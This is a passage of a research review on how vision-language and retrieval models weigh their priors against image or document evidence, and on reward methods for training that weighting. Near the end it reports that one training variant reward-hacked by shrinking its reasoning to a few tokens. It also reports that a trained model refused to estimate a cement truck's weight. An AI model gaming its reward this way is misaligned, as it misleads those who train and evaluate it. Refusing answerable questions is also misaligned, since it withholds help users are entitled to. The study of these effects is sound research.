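1. Choose questions with two candidate answers. Include some where the prior favors the right answer, some where it favors the wrong one and some where it favors neither.
2. Record the model's log-odds between the answers with no evidence, with each source alone and with sources that disagree.
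3. Repeat this with each source degraded in several steps.
4. Fit the prior coefficient and evidence weights that best predict the combined answers.
5. Compare the weights with those that the model's errors on each source alone would justify.
6. Run the same questions on every checkpoint.

The fit must measure evidence on a scale that training cannot shift. Barua and colleagues define the image's evidence as the change the image causes when it is the only source. This works for studying how a model combines an image with a passage. But when the image is the only source, this definition sets its weight to 1, so a checkpoint that had begun to discount images would appear to have weaker image evidence rather than a lower weight on it.

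A model's error rate can be used to calculate how much weight it should give to a picture. Suppose a checkpoint correctly reads 95% of pictures of a given quality when the objects in them have no usual color or number of parts. Such a picture should then shift the log-odds of the model's answer by $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. If the shift is only 1.5, the model is giving the picture about half the weight that its accuracy justifies. If training had instead damaged the model's ability to read pictures, so that it was right only 75% of the time, the justified shift would be only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

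The error rate distinguishes these two cases because it does not depend on the weight, provided that the test records the model's most probable answer rather than a random sample. When the prior favors no answer, halving the log-odds does not change which answer is most probable.

The prior also needs a fixed scale, because training may strengthen the preference the model shows when it has only the question. If researchers measure each prior once, on the starting model, the prior coefficient will capture both a stronger preference and greater reliance on it.

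### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Before training, a model has an evidence weight $\beta$ of 0.9 and a prior coefficient $a$ of 1.0. Afterward, these are 0.5 and 1.3. On a question where the prior log-odds for the right answer are −2, the evidence needed to bring the total to zero is

$$e = \frac{2a}{\beta}$$

This is 2.2 (2.0/0.9) before training and 5.2 (2.6/0.5) afterward. To overturn the prior, the picture must favor the right answer by about 9 to 1 before training and about 180 to 1 afterward.

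| Question | Prior | Evidence | Probability of right answer before | Probability of right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior is wrong, clear picture | −2 | +3 | 67% | 25% |
| Prior is right, clear picture | +2 | +3 | 99% | 98% |
| Prior is right, poor picture | +2 | +0.5 | 92% | 95% |

A benchmark could easily miss this change. If 95% of its questions are of the third type and 5% of the first, average accuracy rises from 90.8% to 91.1%.

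Comparing the model's answers to questions that differ only in the evidence or only in the prior reveals the two weights. After training, the log-odds on the first question are −2.6 + 1.5 = −1.1. If the evidence were +1 instead of +3, the log-odds would be −2.1, so two units of evidence change them by 1.0, which implies a weight of 0.5 on the evidence. With the clear picture and no prior, the log-odds would be +1.5, so the prior of −2 lowers them by 2.6, which implies a weight of 1.3 on the prior.

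Measurement noise pulls fitted weights toward zero, so a checkpoint that has only become more erratic could seem to give its evidence less weight. With one source of evidence, if noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the measured evidence, a true weight of 0.9 will look like about 0.68.

Basavaraj and Chandel correct for this by asking each question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders. Taking the difference between the two readings cancels the true evidence and leaves only noise. The noise variance in the average of the two readings is a quarter of the variance of their difference, so they subtract that amount before fitting the weights. They checked the method on simulated models with known weights of 0.7 for images and 1.6 for text. Ordinary regression gave average estimates of 0.45 and 1.20, while the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

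### Sorting cases by the model's prior

The full test requires the probabilities of specific answers, but a coarser test needs only a model's verdicts on whether claims are true. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced such a test, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first had each of seven models judge the claims repeatedly without evidence. They then sorted each model's verdicts by whether they were right and whether they stayed the same in every run, treating consistency as a sign of confidence.

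One study measured how often accurate evidence corrected a model's wrong first verdict, and how often the model kept a correct first verdict after seeing evidence that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the truth.

| Verdict without evidence | Outcome measured | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, consistent | Kept despite false evidence | 72% | 51% |
| Right, inconsistent | Kept despite false evidence | 44% | 61% |
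| Wrong, consistent | Corrected by accurate evidence | 41% | 30% |
| Wrong, inconsistent | Corrected by accurate evidence | 67% | 47% |

As the log-odds equation predicts, DeepSeek-V3's confident verdicts were harder to overturn, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen3-32B's right verdicts were easier to overturn when they had been consistent, although only about 3% of claims were in its right but inconsistent group. Without evidence, 88% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts were right, compared with 64% of DeepSeek-V3's. After false evidence, each model still judged about 45% of claims correctly.

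Sun and colleagues summarize each model with a margin, the correction rate plus the persistence rate minus 1. The margin is positive if accurate evidence corrects a model more often than false evidence misleads it. They calculate one margin for claims on which the model's verdicts were consistent and another for claims on which they varied, then add the two. The totals are +0.235 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.115 for Qwen3-32B. Nearly half of DeepSeek-V3's total therefore comes from the 7% of claims on which its verdicts varied.

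The two rates are more useful than the margin for tracking training. A model that relied more on its prior after training would keep more right verdicts and correct fewer wrong ones, and the margin might not change. Researchers would also need to keep using the groups defined by the starting model's verdicts, because training can change which verdicts are right and consistent.

Neither rate measures whether the weighting is appropriate. A model given a plausible false document may have only its prior as a reason to reject it, so following the document can be reasonable.

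A second part of PAVE tests models on 3,995 claims about news events from after their training data ended. All of these claims are true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it saw a document would get a perfect score. Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its consistent errors on these claims, compared with 31% on the older ones. Sun and colleagues interpret the higher rate as openness to new information, but it could also come from a tendency to answer "true" when given a document.

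### Taking the image away

The simplest way to test how much weight a model gives to images is to remove them. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,548 Vietnamese questions from school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Five closed models averaged 51.5% accuracy without the visual material, about twice the 25.9% expected from guessing. When they had the image, 42% of their errors were the same answers they had given without it.

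These unchanged errors made up 47% of the errors by Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, which was the highest share of any model. Dang and colleagues conclude that even top models are disproportionately prone to relying on their priors when they fail. But Gemini 3 Pro also had the fewest unchanged errors as a share of all questions, at 5.5%, compared with 15.2% for GPT-4.1. Unchanged errors were a large share of its errors partly because it made few errors of other kinds.

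The same data can be used to avoid this problem by measuring how often a model changes a wrong answer when it is given the image. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 36% of the questions without the image and kept the same wrong answer on 5.5% of all questions, so it changed its wrong answer about 85% of the time. The average for the five models was about 78%. This measure is still imperfect, because a model can choose a tempting wrong option for different reasons with and without the image.

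Blank-image tests can also give a misleading picture of how much a model relies on its prior. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO kept nearly 94% of its performance in a blind test. Such ratios give credit for lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues remove that credit with

$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are accuracy without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For the untrained model they examined, two benchmarks looked almost identical on the raw ratio, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse. After the correction, they were 0.27 and 0.66.

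A blank image and a missing image can also produce opposite results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose actions from pictures of a road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action on 90% of frames when a gray rectangle replaced the picture, but on only 10% when there was no image.

The same experiment shows why researchers should also repeat the original input. When Kimi K3 received the identical picture twice, its choices matched only 21% of the time. Its choice with a blank image matched its original choice 23% of the time, so that low rate doesn't show that it relied heavily on the picture.

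Removing the image completely reveals little about how precisely a model uses it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that models fell to near chance with no image, but that severe masking or added noise had little effect on their accuracy, perhaps because the questions needed only a rough impression of the scene. Degrading the evidence in steps would show how much of its detail the model needs.

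### Images that contradict common knowledge

The evidence in an altered image contradicts the model's prior, but an error could mean either that the model cannot read the image or that its prior overrides what it reads. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They assembled 650 images that match expectations and 510 that contradict them, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked about counting, color, shape, direction and spatial relations. They then added solved examples of the same task, with other images, to the prompt.

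Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both. The model could evidently read many of the altered images before it saw the examples.

It is less certain why the examples helped. The prompts balanced ordinary and altered images where possible, which may have raised the model's estimate of how common altered images were in this test and made it rely less on its prior. That would also explain why its accuracy at counting legs on ordinary images fell by 6.3 points. Whatever the reason, the method suits the checkpoint test. If accuracy on altered images falls during training and examples restore it, the model can still read the images, but if examples don't restore it, training may have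 damaged that ability.

Basavaraj and Chandel use matched pairs to try to separate a preference for text from a prior. For example, a photograph of a dog comes with a document that says "cat", and a photograph of a cat comes with a document that says "dog". A model that follows the text answers "cat" and then "dog", while a model with a strong prior for dogs answers "dog" both times. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in both halves of 41% of pairs. It gave the same answer twice in another 41%, which they attribute to priors.

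That conclusion is doubtful because the two photographs may not be equally clear. A model with no preference for dogs could answer "dog" both times by following a clear photograph of a dog and then, when the photograph of a cat is unclear, following the document that says "dog". LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in about 61% of the paired items. If it had done so at random at that rate, it would have given the same answer twice in 47% of pairs, more than the 41% observed. Measuring the prior directly, by asking the question alone, would be more convincing.

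### Other ways the test can mislead

An unchanged answer counts against a model only if the right answer has changed, and Xu's frame shuffling may not change it. Ye and colleagues also include pairs of plots that differ but have the same answer, so a model must ignore irrelevant changes as well as respond to relevant ones. *Evidence-RL* compares the effect of removing the region that should contain the evidence with the effect of removing other regions of similar size. This helps distinguish use of the evidence from a general sensitivity to missing patches.

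A model may also write a different answer from the supplied one it rates most probable. When Barua and colleagues let models reason before choosing, the models' choices matched the measured preference 82–94% of the time in the third of cases where that preference was strongest, but only 63–69% where it was weakest.

Capitalization alone can distort the measurement. Gemma3-4B tended to write "No" with a capital letter, so it gave the supplied answer "no" very little probability. In a sample of 90 questions, the median combined probability of the two supplied answers was about 0.00000003. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised the median to about 0.6. Because training often changes how a model formats its answers, a checkpoint could appear to weigh evidence differently when only its phrasing had changed. Recording the model's written answers as well would help catch this.

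A model that has memorized test questions can answer them without the evidence, which makes its prior look stronger. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it recognized 253 of the Vietnamese questions, and Dang and colleagues traced 56 of these to the original exams. Removing the 56 changed average accuracy by only 0.06 points, but this check misses any question that a model remembers without mentioning it. Altered images that appeared in the training data, such as a peacock with three legs, can make the prior look weaker, because the model may remember the alteration. Newly generated images avoid both problems. Withholding the image can show whether a new question gives away its answer, as in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

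The test also needs a scorer that does not share the model's prior. If the checkpoint scored itself, its standard could shift along with its answers, and the test might show no change. Basavaraj and Chandel match answers to a fixed vocabulary, so they don't need a judge. For open-ended answers, researchers could use a separate, unchanging judge and first check how much its accuracy drops when they swap the reference answers.

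### Isolating the effect of self-grading

If the evidence weight falls during self-rewarding training, self-grading is not necessarily the cause, since Xu's video model became less sensitive to its input while training on an answer key. Three training runs could help to separate the explanations:

| Run | Source of the reward | What the grader receives |
|---|---|---|
| External | Answer key | Answer and key |
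| Sighted self-grade | The policy's own judgment | Question, answer and image |
| Blind self-grade | The policy's own judgment | Question and answer |

The three runs would differ only in the reward. All would start from the same model and use the same questions, images and number of updates, and the policy would see the image in every run. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, changed what the policy saw during training.

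If the evidence weight falls by the same amount in all three runs, the likely cause is the training questions or reinforcement learning in general. If it falls only in the blind run, the problem is that the grader lacks the evidence. If it falls in both self-graded runs but not in the external one, showing the grader the image is not enough to fix the problem. Researchers should also measure the weight the grader gives the image before training, to check that the sighted grader actually uses it.

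The self-graded runs will also contain more reward errors than the external run, which could slow learning no matter which questions the errors fall on. A fourth run could control for this by using the answer key but flipping rewards at random, so that right and wrong answers are each misgraded as often as they are under self-grading. If the self-graded runs still lose more evidence weight than this run, the difference would come from which questions the grader gets wrong, such as those where the image contradicts its prior.

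The way researchers hide the image from the grader also matters. *MJ1* (2026) tested a vision-language model as a judge with real, blank and mismatched images. With a blank image, the judge invented observations that could fit the answer by chance. With a mismatched image, taken from another question, it accurately described the wrong scene, and that description tended to contradict the answer. A mismatched image could therefore penalize correct answers instead of merely withholding evidence. A cleaner test would leave the image out and not ask the grader to describe one.

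Each run would need several random seeds and enough questions where the prior and the evidence conflict. Researchers should decide in advance how small a difference counts as no change. Ye and colleagues did this for one of their visual tests, setting the limit at 5 percentage points in either direction.

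## Training methods that restore the weight of evidence

If such a test showed that self-grading had led a model to give less weight to evidence, a developer could change how the model is rewarded. Rewards could come from more than one model, or depend on whether the evidence affected the answer or whether the model can put what it observed into words. Separating the grade from the reward, as Africa and Ting did, would not be enough, because it addresses only inflated grades.

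None of the studies below fitted a prior coefficient and an evidence weight before and after training. They report accuracy and indirect measures of grounding, which are better evidence that a method helps than of why it helps.

### Taking the reward from several models

Tan and colleagues replace the single policy with an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer and train on the result. Their method starts from several copies of one model and treats each question as follows:

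1. Each of the $K$ copies samples its own group of rollouts. Copy $k$ gives answer $j$ in a share $p_j^{(k)}$ of them.
2. The procedure averages these shares, $\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_j^{(k)}$. The answer $m$ with the highest average wins the vote.
3. A rollout with answer $a_i$ earns a blend of the hard and soft agreement rewards, $r_i = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = m] + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{p}_{a_i}$, where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = m]$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 otherwise.
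4. The procedure chooses which rollouts to train on. If each copy sampled $G$ rollouts, it keeps up to $\alpha G$ with the winning answer and up to $(1-\bar{p}_j)G$ with each other answer.
5. One of the copies trains on the chosen rollouts, including those that other copies wrote.

The blend $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winning answer. It is roughly that answer's average share, adjusted for the probabilities the copies assigned to the words in their own rollouts. Step 4 also uses adjusted shares. When the vote is close, $\alpha$ is low, so a minority answer keeps some credit and fewer rollouts with the winning answer are used in the update.

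Suppose two copies each answer the rickshaw question eight times. The first answers "two" six times and "three" twice, while the second answers "three" every time. "Three" wins with 62.5% of the pooled vote. Without the adjustment for word probabilities, each "three" scores 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.86, and each "two" scores 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14. The update uses five of the ten "three" rollouts and five of the six "two" rollouts. If the first copy had used only its own vote, it would have reinforced "two".

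After training, the procedure merges the copies into one model, so running the finished model takes no extra resources. Training with two copies needs about twice the memory but no more rollouts. The method doesn't need an answer key, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO this way and tested it on six sets of competition-style math problems. Average accuracy rose from 25.7% to 37.5%. That is 2.2 points above the best of the other self-rewarding methods (35.3%) and 1.4 points below training on true answers (38.9%). Tan and colleagues report these differences as relative percentages, 6.2% and 3.6%.

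The shortfall was much larger on synthetic arithmetic, where four copies reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for one model voting alone and 93.2% for true answers. Pooling the votes accounted for 10.2 of the 14.1 points gained over the single model, the blended reward for 2.0, and the choice of rollouts for 1.9. On MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects, the ensemble beat the best other self-rewarding method by only 0.3 points.

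### When every copy has the same prior

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. On the earlier question, a model that gives the image half its proper weight is right 38% of the time, and a vote among nine of its rollouts is right about 22% of the time. If three models with the same prior and the same weights contribute nine rollouts each, the vote is right only about 10% of the time. The larger vote has less sampling error, so it reproduces the shared mistake more reliably.

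A shared mistake also looks like confidence. If every copy wrongly answers "two", $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the method gives that answer its full hard reward. By contrast, if one copy is right 38% of the time and another weighs the image properly and is right 73% of the time, the right answer gets 55% of the vote on average.

The copies that Tan and colleagues train all start from the same model, so they begin with the same priors. They diverge because each trains on different questions. The researchers tracked this by measuring how much more accurate the pooled vote was than the average copy. The advantage was 0.5 percentage points at the start of training and 4.9 points two-fifths of the way through, but it fell to 2.1 points by the end. The copies may have come to share more mistakes, or they may have had fewer mistakes left for the vote to correct.

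The method does less well on questions where the pooled majority was wrong. On these, the chosen rollouts had an average reward error of 0.505. That is better than the 0.655 from using every rollout, but wrong answers still receive a lot of credit.

Even models from different developers can share priors. In *Evidence-RL*, three models answered that the rickshaw had two tires. Two were from the Qwen family and the third was LLaVA-v1.6-7B, so an ensemble of the three would have been unanimous. Tan and colleagues tested only text questions, so it is unknown how well the method handles images that contradict a common expectation.

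### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

*Evidence-RL* changes what the reward measures. During training, it hides the part of the image that should contain the evidence and checks whether the model's answer becomes less probable. For a question $q$ about an image $I$, let $y$ be the policy's response and $\Omega$ a region of the image. The procedure replaces the image tokens in that region with the average of the neighboring tokens, which gives an altered image $I_{\setminus\Omega}$. The drop in support for the response is

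$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the response. Hiding any part of an image can disturb a model, so the procedure also hides three other regions of the same size. It then calculates a margin:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{other}})}{\text{std}(s_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

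The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if hiding the evidence lowers support for the answer more than hiding the other regions does. The reward combines the margin with a correctness score $R_{\text{ans}}$:

$$r = R_{\text{ans}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

The table shows the result for invented numbers. In this example, hiding the other regions lowers the log-probability of the response by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

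| Drop when the evidence is hidden | Margin | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.76 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.76 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

A correct answer that doesn't depend on the evidence can therefore earn less than a wrong answer that does. In the example of the car with four wheels, the rollout that relied on what sedans usually look like earned 0.11, and the one that inspected the car earned 0.78.

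Training with this reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine benchmarks by 5.94 points, from 61.19 to 67.13. The next-best reinforcement-learning method in the comparison gained 2.80 points. On *FREAK*, whose images contradict common knowledge, the score rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, which is still far below human accuracy.

Those other methods used different training data. A fairer comparison comes from two training runs of a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, which used the same 15,314 examples and 2,000 steps. The run with the evidence reward averaged 73.80, compared with 61.22 for the run with a correctness reward alone.

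Better use of evidence probably doesn't explain the whole average difference of 12.58 points. Training on correctness alone lowered the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, from 66.2% to 36.0%. That drop suggests broader damage to the model, and MMMU alone accounts for 4.4 points of the average difference. The starting scores also look too low. The untrained model scored 47.2% on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, so it may often have failed to give a readable answer.

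*FREAK* is more informative about priors. Qwen3.5-9B scored 10.0% on it before training, 18.7% after training only on correctness against an answer key, and 23.1% after training with the evidence reward. Training on correctness alone thus produced about two-thirds of the improvement. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which started from higher scores, the evidence reward raised the nine-benchmark average by only 1.33 points.

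### What the evidence reward can miss

The signal depends on hiding the right region. When the researchers hid a randomly chosen object instead, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. If the reward measured only general sensitivity to missing patches, the margin would have persisted. But hiding the intended region had a larger effect than hiding a random one in only 64% of cases, so the signal is noisy for any single response.

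An answer can also depend on a region that the model hasn't read correctly. A model might look at the rickshaw's wheels, recognize the kind of vehicle and answer "two" from memory. Hiding the wheels could then lower its support for "two", making the margin positive even though the model never counted them. Only the correctness score stops training from reinforcing that answer. If a developer replaced the answer key with a majority vote, the reward would favor popular answers that depend on the region, and "two" might be one of them.

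The method therefore needs both correct answers and the location of the evidence. For the locations, the researchers used boxes that people had drawn around objects in COCO, a public collection of photographs. These boxes cost less than most labels because nobody has to draw new ones for each question, but they suit questions about objects better than questions about a whole scene. Xu's results with video suggest that a developer should also apply such a reward early, before the model comes to rely on a shortcut.

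One variant averaged the margin over all the words in the model's reasoning instead of measuring it on the final answer. The model learned to raise this average by dropping words that didn't depend on the image. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, the model wrote only "The beds" before answering 2.

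They describe this as reward hacking, and the variant did earn more reward in training while improving slightly less on average across the nine benchmarks (10.60 points versus 11.34). But it scored higher on *FREAK* (30.4% versus 23.1%). Short reasoning may have given the model less opportunity to return to its prior. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit Tian and colleagues' finding that long reasoning can make perception errors worse.

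### Making the model put its observations into words

A model can also do part of the checking itself. In *Vision-SR1*, Li and colleagues reward the model for answering correctly in each of two passes, first with the image and then with only its own description of the image. The second reward credits the model for its description.

The procedure calculates a separate advantage for each pass and weights the two equally in the update. If it added the rewards instead, a good description followed by bad reasoning would earn the same total as a poor description followed by a lucky answer. The second pass needs no extra model. Twenty training steps took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO.

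For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.5% before training, 50.7% after training on correct answers alone, and 52.2% with the description reward added. Adding the description reward helped Mimo-VL-7B more, raising its average from 46.0% with correct answers alone to 49.5%.

Li and colleagues' language shortcut rate is the share of all questions, not just those answered correctly, on which a model reaches the right answer without an adequate description. A description counts as inadequate if another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't reach the correct answer from it. The description reward barely changed the average rate, but it lowered the rate on some tests and raised it on others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% on HallusionBench but rose from 10.8% to 13.4% on RealWorldQA, a set of real-world photographs.

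The shortcut rate is hard to compare between models with different accuracy. Suppose a fifth of a model's right answers come with inadequate descriptions. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and that fraction stays the same, its shortcut rate rises from 8% to 12%. An inadequate description also doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it can still see the image when it writes its answer in the first pass.

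A related weakness is that a description can earn the full reward without mentioning the detail the question asks about. If a picture shows an ordinary rickshaw with two tires, the description "a rickshaw" is enough for the model to answer "two" from its prior in the second pass. With a three-tired rickshaw, the same description would lead to the wrong answer and earn nothing. So this reward, like an answer key, trains careful observation mainly through questions on which the prior is wrong. The model could also pass the test by stating the answer in the description and describing nothing else.

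### Questions the image can answer for itself

Both image methods need correct answers from an outside source. *SSL4RL* avoids this by altering an image and asking the model what changed. In one task, the procedure rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model must name the angle. In another, it cuts out a patch, and the model must identify which quarter of the picture the patch came from. The alteration determines the correct answer, so the model's confidence can't affect it.

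Training on rotation raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, from 73.0% to 80.4%, and training on patches raised it to 80.1%. Gains on SEED-Bench, a similar test, reached 8.9 points.

The researchers interpret the rotation result as learning that goes against common sense. Models' priors favor upright people and buildings, and the untrained model did little better than chance at naming the angle. Because the procedure chooses all four angles equally often, a model that always answered "upright" would be right only a quarter of the time. In terms of the earlier calculation, the prior is usually wrong, so the task rewards relying on the evidence.

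Not every such task helps. When the model instead had to say whether two altered pictures came from the same original, MMBench accuracy fell to 69.3%. The researchers think the alterations were so mild that the model could succeed by noticing superficial similarities. Stronger alterations recovered much of the loss. The benchmarks don't distinguish seeing better from giving evidence more weight, so it's unclear whether a model trained on rotation would be less likely to give a rickshaw two tires.

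### Rewarding support from documents

For text, a reward can depend on whether the evidence supports what the model wrote. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a separate work from *Evidence-RL*) does this for heart diagnoses and American bar exam questions. It uses a small, fixed entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.

The procedure pairs the main facts of a case with one further piece of evidence at a time, such as a scan report or a legal passage. For each pair, it subtracts the probability that the evidence contradicts the model's reasoning from the probability that it supports it. The grounding score $g$ is whichever of these differences is furthest from zero, so it lies between −1 and 1. The full reward is

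$$r = f + c + 2 \cdot \frac{g+1}{2}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format and $c$ measures correctness, from 0 to 1. In the required format, a correct response earns 4 if the evidence fully supports its reasoning, 3 if the evidence is neutral and 2 if the evidence contradicts it. A wrong response with full support earns 3. The reward therefore ranks a well-supported mistake above a correct answer that the evidence contradicts.

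Tamo and colleagues trained several models this way on 3,700 patient cases and tested them on 1,000 others. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were both wrong and contradicted fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. F1, which combines how many of the correct diagnoses the model found with how many of its suggestions were right, rose from 37.0 to 54.5.

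Most of that improvement in F1 came from the correctness reward. Training on correctness and format alone produced a higher F1 of 57.5, with an average grounding score of 0.56. Adding the grounding reward raised the grounding score to 0.77 but lowered F1 by 3.0 points. F1 fell by 2.9 points in one Gemma model and 4.9 in another.

On the bar exam, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error for 173 questions. But the share of its correct answers that the evidence supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. If the entailment model is right, training changed the model's use of evidence more than its accuracy.

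A model trained to score well with an entailment model may learn that scorer's quirks, so Tamo and colleagues regraded the diagnoses with a different entailment model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose in all five models they tested, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with nearly 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B under the original scorer. They suggest that the second scorer was less sensitive because it had no medical training.

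Both scorers assess only what the model wrote. A model could recall an answer and then find a passage that supports it, and it would get the same reward as if it had taken the answer from the passage. The image method in *Evidence-RL* tests dependence on the evidence more directly because it removes the evidence and checks how the answer changes. A similar test should be possible with documents, by deleting the relevant passage and comparing the effect with that of deleting other passages.

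Long documents may increase the need to reward more than the final answer. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues) reports that finding the right evidence is the main bottleneck in long-context reasoning, and that a reward for correct answers fails to penalize lucky guesses.

### Learning when to use stored knowledge

A retrieved document can be less reliable than a model's own knowledge. *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use both. A frozen copy of the model writes a statement of its knowledge about the question. The model being trained then reads this statement and the retrieved documents, reasons about them and answers. Its reward is the overlap between its answer and the correct one. The procedure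 withholds the statement on a random half of the training examples, so the model also learns to compare the documents with its knowledge when that knowledge isn't written out.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test. In the last column, the model sees one correct document and nine that are irrelevant or contradict it. Without documents, the untrained model was right 28.7% of the time.

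| Method | One correct document | Ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, documents only | 60.5% | 31.1% |
| Untrained, states its knowledge first | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| New method, without the statement | 69.9% | 66.3% |
| New method, with the statement | 69.4% | 66.6% |

Prompting the untrained model to state its knowledge first raised its score by 10.8 points when most of the documents were bad and lowered it by 7.5 points when the only document was correct. The prompt seems to have made the model rely more on its prior in both cases. Training nearly removed this trade-off. With a single correct document, the trained model that stated its knowledge first scored about the same as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with ten documents it scored 3.6 points higher.

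Ordinary reinforcement learning had already gained 31.9 points over the untrained model on ten documents, so most of the benefit came from training on mixed documents with known answers. Similarly, people in the experiment by Gibo and colleagues learned how far to trust a handle because they saw the true target after each reach. A model that graded itself would not get that feedback.

### Too much weight on evidence

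Training should teach the model to weight evidence according to its reliability, rather than as heavily as possible. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and a document supports the only alternative. The model's prior log-odds for its answer are +2.20. The document contributes −1.10 if documents of this kind are right 75% of the time, and −4.60 if they are right 99% of the time. The table shows the results when the model gives the document its proper weight of 1, too much weight, or too little.

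| Document's accuracy | Weight on document | Total log-odds | Answer chosen | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | +1.10 | Model's own | 75% |
| 75% | 3 | −1.10 | Document's | 25% |
| 99% | 1 | −2.40 | Document's | 92% |
| 99% | 0.3 | +0.82 | Model's own | 8% |

A reward for dependence or support can push a model toward the mistake in the second row, because the reward never falls when the model relies more on the evidence. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the retrieved evidence is reliable, and that a well-supported answer may look authoritative even when it is wrong.

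An answer key doesn't introduce this bias, provided the training questions include both good and bad documents. In this example, the weight must be below 2 to give the better answer for the 75% document and above 0.48 to give it for the 99% document. Training on both would penalize weights outside this range but wouldn't distinguish among weights within it. Documents with more varied reliabilities would narrow the range.

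The model trained with the evidence reward over-corrects in a different way on ScienceQA questions with blank images. A blank image adds nothing to the log-odds, whatever its weight, so a model that combines its sources properly should fall back on its prior. When asked what a cement truck weighs, this model declined to answer, as if its prior had a coefficient of zero. *Evidence-RL* treats this as the intended behavior because a model shouldn't substitute an expectation for missing evidence. That is reasonable if the question asks what a picture shows, but a model can sensibly answer a question about a cement truck's weight without one.

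The damage seems limited. All four models still improved on ScienceQA as a whole, by 0.8 to 5.5 points, and Qwen3.5-9B lost an average of only 0.27 points on eight text-only tests of science and common sense.

Some developers want models to decline to answer when they lack enough evidence. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model both for grounding its answers in retrieved documents and for abstaining when the documents are insufficient. This suits a system that must answer only from a company's files. A general assistant would do better to distinguish a question that the documents don't settle from one that it can't answer at all.

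Misleading documents remain a problem even for the model trained to balance both sources. Yuan and colleagues tested models on Natural Questions with five retrieved documents, none of which contained the right answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 21.1% without documents to 12.4% with them. For a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell from 25.2% to 16.2%. Their method reduced the loss, but accuracy still fell from 25.7% to 20.7%.
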